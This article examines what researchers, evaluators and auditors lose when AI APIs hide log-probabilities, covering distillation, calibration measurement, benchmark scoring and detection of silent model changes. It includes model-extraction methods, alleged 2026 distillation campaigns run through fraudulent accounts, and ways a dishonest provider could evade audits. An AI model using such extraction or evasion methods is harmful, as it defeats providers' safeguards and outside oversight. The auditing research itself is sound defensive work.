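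In tests with a smaller student, training on plain top-k targets with 25 or fewer tokens gave worse predictions of new text than training without a teacher. Plain top-k training treats the hidden tokens as impossible, so the student becomes overconfident about the visible ones. Giving the missing probability to the token that actually came next corrects this. With that change, the top 20 tokens closed 73% of the gap between training without a teacher and training on the full distribution, and the top 100 closed 97%. An extractor with an API's top-20 list could give the missing probability to the token that the teacher sampled.

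Sampled tokens avoid the problem because on average they match the full distribution. With 12 sampled tokens per position, the training gradient was within 4 degrees of the gradient from the full distribution, while the gradient from the top 12 probabilities was 58 degrees off.

A customer without log-probabilities can build soft targets by sampling the next token many times at each position. For 2,000 solutions of 150 tokens each, 100 draws per position require 30 million samples. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, these would cost about $20 if the API returned 100 samples per request and let the customer supply the start of the answer. The method wouldn't work on a model that always reasons before it answers, and it would be far too expensive for the billions of positions in the Samsung experiment.

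### How the gain changes with more data

If scores mainly reduce noise, their advantage should shrink as the student sees more data. It did in one of Anshumann and colleagues' experiments with a student of 300 million parameters. After 10 billion training tokens, the student's prediction loss was 2.75 with the teacher's full distribution and 2.81 without it. After 100 billion tokens, the loss was 2.48 either way, although the distilled student still scored 1.2 points higher on language tasks. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where replacing soft targets with labels hurt the student most when it had few training images.

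An extractor can thus make up for some of the missing precision by collecting more text. Nobody has measured how much more text this takes for large language models, and the amount probably depends on the task, since the Llama student gained much more from scores than the Qwen student did.

The teacher's scores are also hard to use when the two models split text into tokens differently. Suppose the teacher splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", while the student splits it into "unhelp" and "ful". The teacher's probabilities after "un" have no direct counterpart in the student's vocabulary. Sampled text avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer can split it again. Zhao and colleagues used one model family to avoid such mismatches. Wang, Nie and their colleagues also paired models from the same family, so their results don't show how much GPT-4o's log-probabilities would help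 a company whose model has its own tokenizer. An extractor would have to convert the scores first and would probably lose some of the gain.

Sampled text mixes the teacher's decisions with its way of writing. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training small models to operate websites, argues that a student wastes effort imitating the teacher's phrasing when it needs only the decisions, such as which button to click. Log-probabilities wouldn't solve this problem, because they describe the same phrasing.

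### The campaigns alleged in 2026

The distillation campaigns that American companies reported in 2026 appear to have run on text. After Anthropic made its February accusations against three Chinese laboratories, it accused Alibaba in June of collecting another 28.8 million exchanges, between 22 April and 5 June, through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers:

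| Company | February count | September count | How it used Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning and turned it into fine-tuning data |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Answered some of its own customers with Claude and saved the exchanges |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none given | Collected coding and tool use |
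| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Collected reasoning and used Claude as a grader |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean up reasoning texts and judge outputs |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

Alibaba's two counts overlap in time, so they can't be added together. SenseTime, a seventh company, bought transcripts from data vendors, by Anthropic's account.

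None of the uses in the table needed log-probabilities, and they cover both kinds of text-only distillation. Alibaba's use of Claude to produce fine-tuning data is sequence-level distillation on a very large scale, and using Claude as a grader resembles the methods that replace the teacher's token scores with written judgements. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. At the companies' volumes, the noise that log-probabilities would remove matters less.

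Other American companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek staff had bypassed its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, Lawfare reported.

Some of the models involved did offer log-probabilities. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of distilling models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the advisory describes the companies extracting reasoning, fine-tuning data, and skills such as software engineering, all of which an extractor can get from text.

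These accounts come from the companies that lost the data and from the American government. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Beijing has rejected the government's claims. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's September report.

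The advisory recommends three immediate actions: detecting suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. None of them involves log-probabilities. Anthropic uses bans, identity checks and classifiers that look for extraction, among other countermeasures. It also summarises Claude's reasoning, which restricts the text itself.

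## What calibration research loses

Distillers can do without a model's scores, but calibration researchers study the scores themselves. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked for calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none, so outsiders have to measure those models' calibration themselves.

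### Ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, and a researcher groups the answers by confidence:

| Group | Confidence scores | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.996 (wrong), 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 | 0.959 | 0.80 | 0.159 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.68, 0.66, 0.64 (wrong), 0.62, 0.60 (wrong) | 0.640 | 0.60 | 0.040 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

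$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_m-\text{average confidence}_m\bigr|$$

For these answers it is 0.5 × 0.159 + 0.5 × 0.040, or 0.100.

Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The right answer at 0.98 confidence adds 0.02 to the total. The wrong answer at 0.996 left 0.004 for the correct one, so it adds 5.52, which is 62% of the total. The average is 0.894. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.214.

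Researchers use more than one measure because a model can get an ECE near zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Log loss and the Brier score penalise that, since both are lowest when the model reports the true probability of each outcome.

### Damage from rounding, truncation and labels

Rounding to two decimals changes each score by at most 0.005, so a group's average confidence also changes by at most 0.005. In the example, the ECE is still 0.100 and the Brier score is still 0.214. Rounding can move a score into the next group, as when 0.896 becomes 0.90, but the researcher can prevent this by setting the group's edge at 0.895. Rounding to one decimal is more harmful because it can change a score by up to 0.05, about as much as some of the calibration errors researchers want to detect.

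Rounding distorts log loss far more. It turns the score of 0.996 into 1.00, which leaves the correct answer with a probability of zero and makes the loss infinite. Software usually replaces the zero with a small number, and the loss then depends on the number chosen. The average loss in the example is 3.80 with 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.87 with 0.005.

Rounding to two decimals also hides the order of near-certain answers. Scores of 0.996 and 0.99999 both become 1.00, although a calibrated model would be wrong once in 250 answers at the lower score and once in 100,000 at the higher one. Every score below 0.005 becomes 0.00, so a customer who wants an alert whenever the chance of fraud passes one in 1,000 can't set that threshold.

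Rounding log-probabilities to two decimals also makes an answer with probability 0.996 look certain, because ln 0.996 is about −0.004, which rounds to zero. But the other answer's log-probability rounds to −5.52, from which its 0.4% probability can be recovered. A researcher studying yes-or-no questions should therefore use the log-probability of the less likely answer.

Log loss can be calculated only if the API shows the probability the model gave to the correct class. Suppose an API reports only the top of three classes, "neutral" at 0.55, and the correct class is "negative". The two hidden classes share 0.45, so the log loss could be anything from 0.80 upwards. Splitting the remainder evenly gives 1.49, but that split is an assumption. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the top answer is unaffected, since it doesn't use the other classes' scores.

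With language models, the same answer can start with different tokens. If a model gives "Yes" 60% and "yes" 10%, a researcher who sees only the first will record 60% confidence in an answer that has a 70% probability. A top-20 list mostly solves this for multiple-choice questions, where little probability lies outside the list, though OpenAI warns that its API sometimes returns fewer alternatives than the customer requested. When an API returns only a label, the researcher can still measure accuracy but has no score to compare it with.

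### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest substitute is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, did this with five open models on four sets of questions, and compared the stated confidence with the probability the model gave to the tokens of the same answer. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, had a mean of 0.433 for stated confidence and 0.308 for token probabilities.

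Stated confidence was also slightly worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A right answer received a higher score than a wrong one 70% of the time with stated confidence and 76% of the time with token probabilities, where guessing would give 50%. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, stated confidence barely distinguished a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

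Training can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the stated confidence of models trained with reinforcement learning is usually worse than their token probabilities. Further training can partly correct this, but customers can't give a closed model that training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that generates several attempts, takes the most common answer and averages the confidence stated in the attempts that reached it. Calibration training cut the method's ECE from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones.

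### Asking several times

Researchers can estimate a model's probability of an answer from how often it gives that answer in repeated samples, but small samples exaggerate miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every question, a researcher who samples one answer per question records a confidence in "yes" of 1 or 0. "Yes" is correct 70% of the time in both groups, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0.7 and the measured ECE is 0.42. With eight samples per question it is still 0.13.

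Sampling also needs a way to decide when two answers agree. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers usually compare meanings, since different words can express the same answer. A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so agreement measures consistency and is only indirect evidence of correctness.

Researchers can also predict correctness with a separate program. A probe does this from the model's internal values, which a text-only API doesn't return, while a judge or calibrator uses only the text. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* trains a calibrator without an answer key. The calibrator's scores may be well calibrated, but they give its own estimate of whether an answer is right, not the model's.

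### One query per question

In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues show how to measure calibration on yes-or-no questions when an API hides its scores but accepts logit bias. They first presented the method in September 2026 as *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias*.

The model answers with the token A or B, one of which means "yes". The auditor adds 50 to the logits of both tokens, so that no other token can win. To test whether the probability of "yes" is at least t, the auditor also subtracts

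$$\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from the logit of the "yes" token. For a threshold of 0.7 this is 0.85. If the model's probability of "yes" is 0.8, the "yes" logit starts 1.39 ahead and still wins. If the probability is 0.6, it starts only 0.41 ahead and loses. Each answer therefore shows which side of the threshold the hidden probability is on.

Plaud and colleagues ask each question once and give different thresholds to different questions, whereas the attack that measures logits with bias alone would repeat the question with new thresholds. Suppose 1,000 questions get a threshold of 0.6 and another 1,000 get 0.7. In the 0.6 set, 500 questions pass, and "yes" is correct for 350 of them. In the 0.7 set, 400 pass, and "yes" is correct for 300. By subtraction, about 100 questions in every 1,000 have a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and "yes" is correct for about 50 of them. A calibrated model would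 be right on about 65, so this model is overconfident in this range by about 15 questions in 1,000. The calibration error is the sum of these gaps over all ranges, ignoring their signs.

The subtraction adds noise because it compares two different sets of questions. Under the error rates that Plaud and colleagues derive, a researcher who can't see the scores needs about 32 times as many questions to halve the error, compared with 8 times as many for one who can.

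The same kind of query can estimate the Brier score if the auditor draws each threshold t at random between 0 and 1. A question scores 2(1 − t) if "yes" is correct but the model's probability of "yes" is below t, 2t if "no" is correct but that probability is at least t, and zero otherwise. The average of these scores equals the Brier score in expectation. On four open models and two question sets, the estimates were within 0.007 of the true values.

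Confident mistakes make log loss harder to estimate. Suppose "yes" is correct and the model gives it a probability of 0.004. The question adds the correct 5.52 to the total on average, but three times out of four it adds 4 or less, and in rare cases nearly 250. Choosing more thresholds near 0 and 1, and weighting the results to compensate, reduced the typical error for one model from 1.15 to 0.26.

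### How close the substitutes come

Plaud and colleagues compared their method with the alternatives on the same four models, using 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and 56,168 true-or-false statements made from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table's third column gives the ECE calculated from the model's true probabilities, and the columns to its right give each method's typical error in estimating it.

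| Model | Questions | True ECE | One threshold query | Stated confidence | 1 sample | 8 samples | Binary search, 4 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.025 | 0.115 | 0.110 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.018 | 0.208 | 0.305 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Mistral-7B | BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.201 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
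| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Averaged over the eight rows, the error is 0.018 for a single threshold query, 0.17 for stated confidence and 0.19 for one sample. Taking eight samples per question matches the threshold query's error but requires eight times as many queries. Stated confidence does worst for Llama on MMLU, where the true ECE is 0.060 and an auditor who relied on stated confidence would have reported about 0.46.

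Qwen is the exception in both sets. Its probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a single sample estimates them well.

The results for the threshold query come mostly from simulation. Plaud and colleagues ran 4,000 real queries with logit bias on the open models, and every answer matched the true probability. For the full experiment, they computed the answers from stored probabilities, and they didn't test a commercial API. The models were also biased toward one letter over the other. Swapping the meanings of A and B changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 points for Mistral and 20 for Llama, so the researchers assigned the letters at random for each question.

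### Where the audit still works

The audit needs logit bias and a temperature of 0, and is useful only where the API withholds log-probabilities. In the tests in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, gpt-5-chat-latest met all three conditions, but OpenAI scheduled it to shut down on 23 July 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 accept both settings but also return 20 log-probabilities, so the audit is unnecessary for them.

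The main obstacle with newer models is that users can't lower the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature and log-probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and doesn't mention logit bias. Even if logit bias works on these models, they still sample their answers at random. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 would answer "yes" only about 63% of the time at a temperature of 1 when the bias is set to test a threshold of 0.7, but the published estimators assume it always would. Anthropic doesn't support logit bias, and Claude models from version 4.7 onwards also return an error for any temperature below 1.

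The audit works best on models whose scores researchers can already read, such as open models running on their own computers. A provider could change that by allowing logit bias and a temperature of 0 for yes-or-no answers. This would also reopen the bias-only attack on the output layer, unless the provider limited how often a customer could repeat a prompt.

### Are the scores dispensable?

One argument for managing without scores is that customers and automated agents usually see only text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that they therefore rely on stated confidence and hedging. Token probabilities also have weaknesses. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that they match accuracy well on multiple-choice questions but much less well on free-form answers.

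*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), however, argues that probabilities come directly from the distribution a model has learned, while stated confidence depends on the model's ability to describe its own uncertainty. The Llama result supports this, since the same model looked well calibrated by one measure and badly calibrated by the other. Sampling is a much better substitute, because an answer's frequency converges on its probability as more answers are drawn. Someone who only needs to know when to trust an answer can use any score that predicts correctness, including stated confidence that has been checked against known answers. But stated confidence can't replace the probabilities in a study of how training changed them.

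Token probabilities aren't a fixed standard either, because they depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang measured the probability of the same answers after two different prompts. The average was 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers and 0.149 after the bare question. With the bare question, the token score was also worse than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The choice of prompt changed which method had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. To make this comparison, the researchers needed the probability of a given answer after text they chose, which customers can rarely get from a commercial API, even one that returns log-probabilities.

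## What evaluators and auditors lose

Calibration researchers study a model's probabilities for their own sake. Evaluators use them to grade answers and compare models, and auditors use them to check that a provider still serves the model it advertises. Evaluators can usually use the model's text output instead if they spend more. Auditors also have cheap text-only tests, but these work worst on the newest reasoning models.

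### Choosing an answer by likelihood

Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, which an evaluator can grade without having the model write anything. In the usual method, described in NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, the evaluator appends each option to the question in turn, sums the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. This suits base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. It also removes the need for a program to find the chosen letter inside a sentence, an advantage that *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) stresses.

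The method has several versions, and they can disagree. Suppose the question is what causes the tides, and option A is "the wind" while option B is "the gravity of the Moon and the Sun". One model could produce all of these results:

| Method | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the option's log-probabilities | −5.0 | −6.4 | A |
| Average log-probability per token | −2.5 | −0.8 | B |
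| Probability that the reply starts with the letter | 3% | 2% | A |
| Written reply | – | "The Moon's gravity pulls on the oceans, so B." | B |

The summed log-probability favours A because A has two tokens and B has eight, and every extra token lowers the total. The letter probabilities mean little here because the model starts its reply with "The" 90% of the time.

Truncation can also leave options in a multiple-choice test without a score. If an API lists only the 20 most likely tokens and the twentieth has a probability of one in 10,000, an option whose letter has a probability of one in 100,000 is left off the list. The evaluator can still see which listed letter is most likely, but if a model nearly always begins its answer with a sentence instead of a letter, all the letters may be missing.

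Scoring an option's full text is even harder, because the evaluator needs log-probabilities for words the model didn't write. NVIDIA's method therefore requires an endpoint that supports both log-probabilities and echo, a combination OpenAI withdrew in 2023.

### How far the methods disagree

*My Answer is C* (2024) and *Look at the Text* (2024) showed that a chat model's first-token probabilities often don't match what it goes on to write. The mismatch matters most for sensitive questions, where the model may refuse to answer while its probabilities for the answer letters still favour one option.

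*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on eight open models with RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions. The researchers also ran the models with a corrected set-up that used each model's own chat format, left room for reasoning and had another language model pick out the final answer. The last column averages the benchmark's five parts.

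| Model | Likelihood | Written answers, original set-up | Written answers, corrected set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.1% | 85.9% | 85.7% |
| Primus-Merged | 73.8% | 79.0% | 75.1% |
| Foundation-Sec | 74.4% | 78.2% | 75.4% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 84.2% | 85.3% | 84.8% |

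The median gap between the first two columns is 2.8 points, and the largest is 40.9. With the corrected set-up, six of the eight models score within two points of their likelihood result. The exceptions are Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS, which normally reason before they answer but cannot do so under likelihood scoring. If the corrected scores fairly measure what these two models know, their likelihood scores are 28 and 58 points too low. Berriche and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of the likelihood comparison because the APIs they used returned no log-probabilities, but these results suggest that carefully graded text is the better test for such models.

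*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) found larger effects when testing 12 open models on 3,679 questions in 26 set-ups that varied option order, prompt format and scoring method. On average, models answered 60% of the questions correctly under every option order, 40% under every prompt format, and 31% under both written and likelihood scoring. Gemma 4 31B ranked first with written answers in the reference set-up but ninth or tenth with likelihood scoring, while Mixtral-8x7B rose from eleventh to at or near first.

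Part of that gap probably exists because Parupudi's two likelihood set-ups didn't show the model the list of options, rather than because they used log-probabilities. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) points out that some questions can hardly be answered without the list. It recommends showing the options, partly because evaluators can then compare open models with closed ones.

Evaluation software already treats many commercial APIs as text-only. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the documentation for the widely used LM Evaluation Harness, lists OpenAI's chat API, Anthropic's API and LiteLLM's gateway to over 100 providers as having no log-probabilities, so the program can use them only for tasks in which the model writes an answer. Log-probabilities for the 20 most likely output tokens don't help, because the program needs log-probabilities for the prompt. According to the program's *API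 Model Backend* documentation, its likelihood and multiple-choice tasks, including the standard version of MMLU, don't run on chat endpoints.

Results that depend on a provider's scores are also fragile, because the provider can withdraw access. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five scoring methods on four models, two of them from OpenAI. OpenAI disabled the endpoints used in the study after it ended, which limits how far anyone can check the results.

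In the most promising substitute, the model writes its own answer without seeing any options, and a second model decides whether it matches a reference answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), this method agreed with human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with one another, while multiple-choice results agreed with them poorly.

### Measurements that text makes expensive

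Perplexity is harder to replace. It measures how well a model predicts a given text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\Bigr)$$

A text's perplexity is calculated from the probability the model gave to each of its tokens. If every token had a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4. One pass through the model gives this number exactly, but a customer with a text-only API has to estimate each token's probability by repeated sampling.

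Researchers use the same probabilities to check whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, since a model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. Without log-probabilities, an outside evaluator has to rely on sampling for this check too.

Accuracy can also hide a change that probabilities would reveal. If an update lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.80 on every question in a 100-question test, the model still gets every question right at temperature 0. At temperature 1, with one sampled answer per question, the expected score falls from 90 to 80, but the standard error of that difference is 5, so the evaluator could easily miss the drop or misjudge its size. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can measure the drop in a single pass, without sampling noise. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*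 (2025) gives this reduction in variance as a reason to let outside evaluators see next-token probabilities.

Likelihood-based evaluation saves compute, but it is less clear that it gives better answers than prompting does. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* classifies statements by how improbable they are under a model, but does not directly compare this method with prompting the same models for an answer.

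### Catching silent changes

Providers sometimes change a model without telling customers, and sometimes they do so by accident. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure went undetected for weeks while they degraded some of Claude's answers. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes the cheapest test for such changes. The auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records the log-probabilities returned with it. These fluctuate between identical requests, so the auditor averages each token's value over several requests before comparing two periods. If one token's average moves from −1.00 to −1.10 and another's from −2.00 to −2.04, the average movement is 0.07. The auditor then randomly reassigns the responses to the two periods many times. If few reassignments produce a movement as large as the real one,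 the model has probably changed.

The study measured sensitivity on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Tracking could reliably detect the removal of about one weight in 1,000. A benchmark of 100 algebra questions detected removal reliably only when one weight in 16 was gone, and MET, a test that compares longer samples of text, only when half were. Tracking also detected a single step of fine-tuning, though all the tests struggled with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

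Chauvin and colleagues built a test for APIs that don't return log-probabilities, called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied. These ties occur because low-precision arithmetic rounds many different logits to the same value; without that rounding, exact ties should be almost impossible. When two tokens are tied, small variations between requests decide which one the model outputs.

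The auditor finds these prompts by sending short random inputs three times each at a temperature of 0 and keeping any that give different answers. For most of the APIs tested, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests. The auditor then samples five such prompts 50 times each as a reference, and later sends each one three more times to check for changes. If the model hasn't changed, a prompt with two evenly tied tokens gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so all five prompts do so in only about one in 1,000 checks. After almost any change to the weights, one token scores higher than the other, so each prompt usually gives identical answers.

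The table shows the price of hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1's rates. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The B3IT and cheaper MET results come from the later study, which used nine models and a wider range of changes, so small differences in AUC between these results and the others mean little.

| Test | Needs log-probabilities | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
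| Log-probability tracking | yes | $0.14 | 91.5 |
| B3IT | no | $2.20 | 90 |
| MET at temperature 0 | no | $67 | 88 |
| MET as first published | no | $146 | 67.0 |
| 100 algebra questions | no | $332 | 87.8 |

Withholding log-probabilities makes a good test about 16 times as expensive, but it still costs only $2.20 a year. B3IT's AUC was 87 for a single step of fine-tuning.

Both methods have found changes in commercial services. Log-probability tracking followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. B3IT flagged eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of these matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had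 redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

B3IT found a usable prompt on at most 78% of 131 endpoints, so Chauvin is too generous in writing, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, that it works on basically any text-only API. It failed completely on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the auditor never sees the first token. It also needs a very low temperature, which the newest OpenAI and Claude models don't allow. Customers of these models can't use log-probability tests either, because the models return no log-probabilities.

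### Checking which model answers

A provider can also cheat by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama endpoints tested deviated from Meta's published weights.

If the advertised model is open, an auditor can supply the missing log-probabilities. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs its own copy of the model and scores each of the provider's answers by how unlikely it is under that copy. Honest providers use different temperatures and hidden instructions, which make all their answers a little more or less likely. To correct for this, the auditor adjusts the copy's temperature until the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too unlikely. Too many such answers suggest that a different model wrote some of the provider's answers.

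An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16. When a provider answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. At each of 26 endpoints that made no substitution, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, it never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

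How easily an auditor can detect a lower-precision copy of a model from its answers depends on the prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model against the 16-bit original. With a prompt that allowed many different answers, the test detected the substitution in 42% of the 4-bit answers, so about 72 queries would expose a provider that used the 4-bit version for a tenth of its traffic. With a prompt whose answers were more predictable, it detected 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. By comparison, 20 precise log-probabilities from one answer are often enough to identify the number format of a model's logits.

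None of this lets a customer confirm which closed model is answering, because outsiders have no copy to compare it with. They can only compare the model with its own past behaviour.

### Who should get the scores

Chauvin proposes that providers return log-probabilities, especially for open-weight and non-frontier models, where he sees no threat of model stealing. The case is very strong for open-weight models, because a rival can download them and nearly all the changes that log-probability tracking found were to such models, although it monitored few closed ones. The argument is weaker for older closed models, since OpenAI asked researchers not to publish the hidden dimensions of two gpt-3.5-turbo models that were still in use.

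Some providers already give customers limited access to log-probabilities. In late 2025, xAI returned eight per token for all the models it offered on OpenRouter. OpenAI returns them to any paying customer for its older non-reasoning models, but not for GPT-6 Astra.

Another proposal is to give trusted evaluators more access than customers get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels. The first allows only queries and answers, the second adds log-probabilities and some internal values, and the third gives full access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues suggest the second level for releases with significant jumps in capability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it, and they want their levels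 to supply a definition. They acknowledge that log-probabilities could reveal a model's hidden dimension, but think non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and activity logs can contain the risk.

A special endpoint for evaluators suits tests before a release, when a few known organisations examine one model, but it is a poor way to monitor a model in use because customers may be getting something different from what that endpoint serves.

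Giving everyone coarse scores would still provide useful information to evaluators and auditors. If log-probabilities were rounded to one decimal, an update that shifted those of 20 tokens by 0.02 each would change about four of the rounded values, enough for an auditor to notice if the values are otherwise stable. Two answer letters with probabilities of 30% and 28% would still have different scores, though 30% and 29% would tie. The rounding would also hide the number format. Evaluators still couldn't score full answers by likelihood, because that requires log-probabilities for text they supply.

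Providers have a reason to be careful, because a precise fingerprint that lets an auditor recognise a model also gives a rival facts about its construction. But auditors need far less data than a rival does. Tracking a model hourly takes 8,760 requests a year, all with the same one-letter prompt, while finding a hidden dimension of 2,048 takes about a million requests, spread over at least 2,048 different prompts.

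A provider could use that difference by returning first-token log-probabilities for a published list of 100 prompts. The answers could reveal at most 100 independent directions, too few to show a hidden dimension in the thousands. But a dishonest provider could recognise the listed prompts and keep answering them with the old model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* warns of this kind of evasion.
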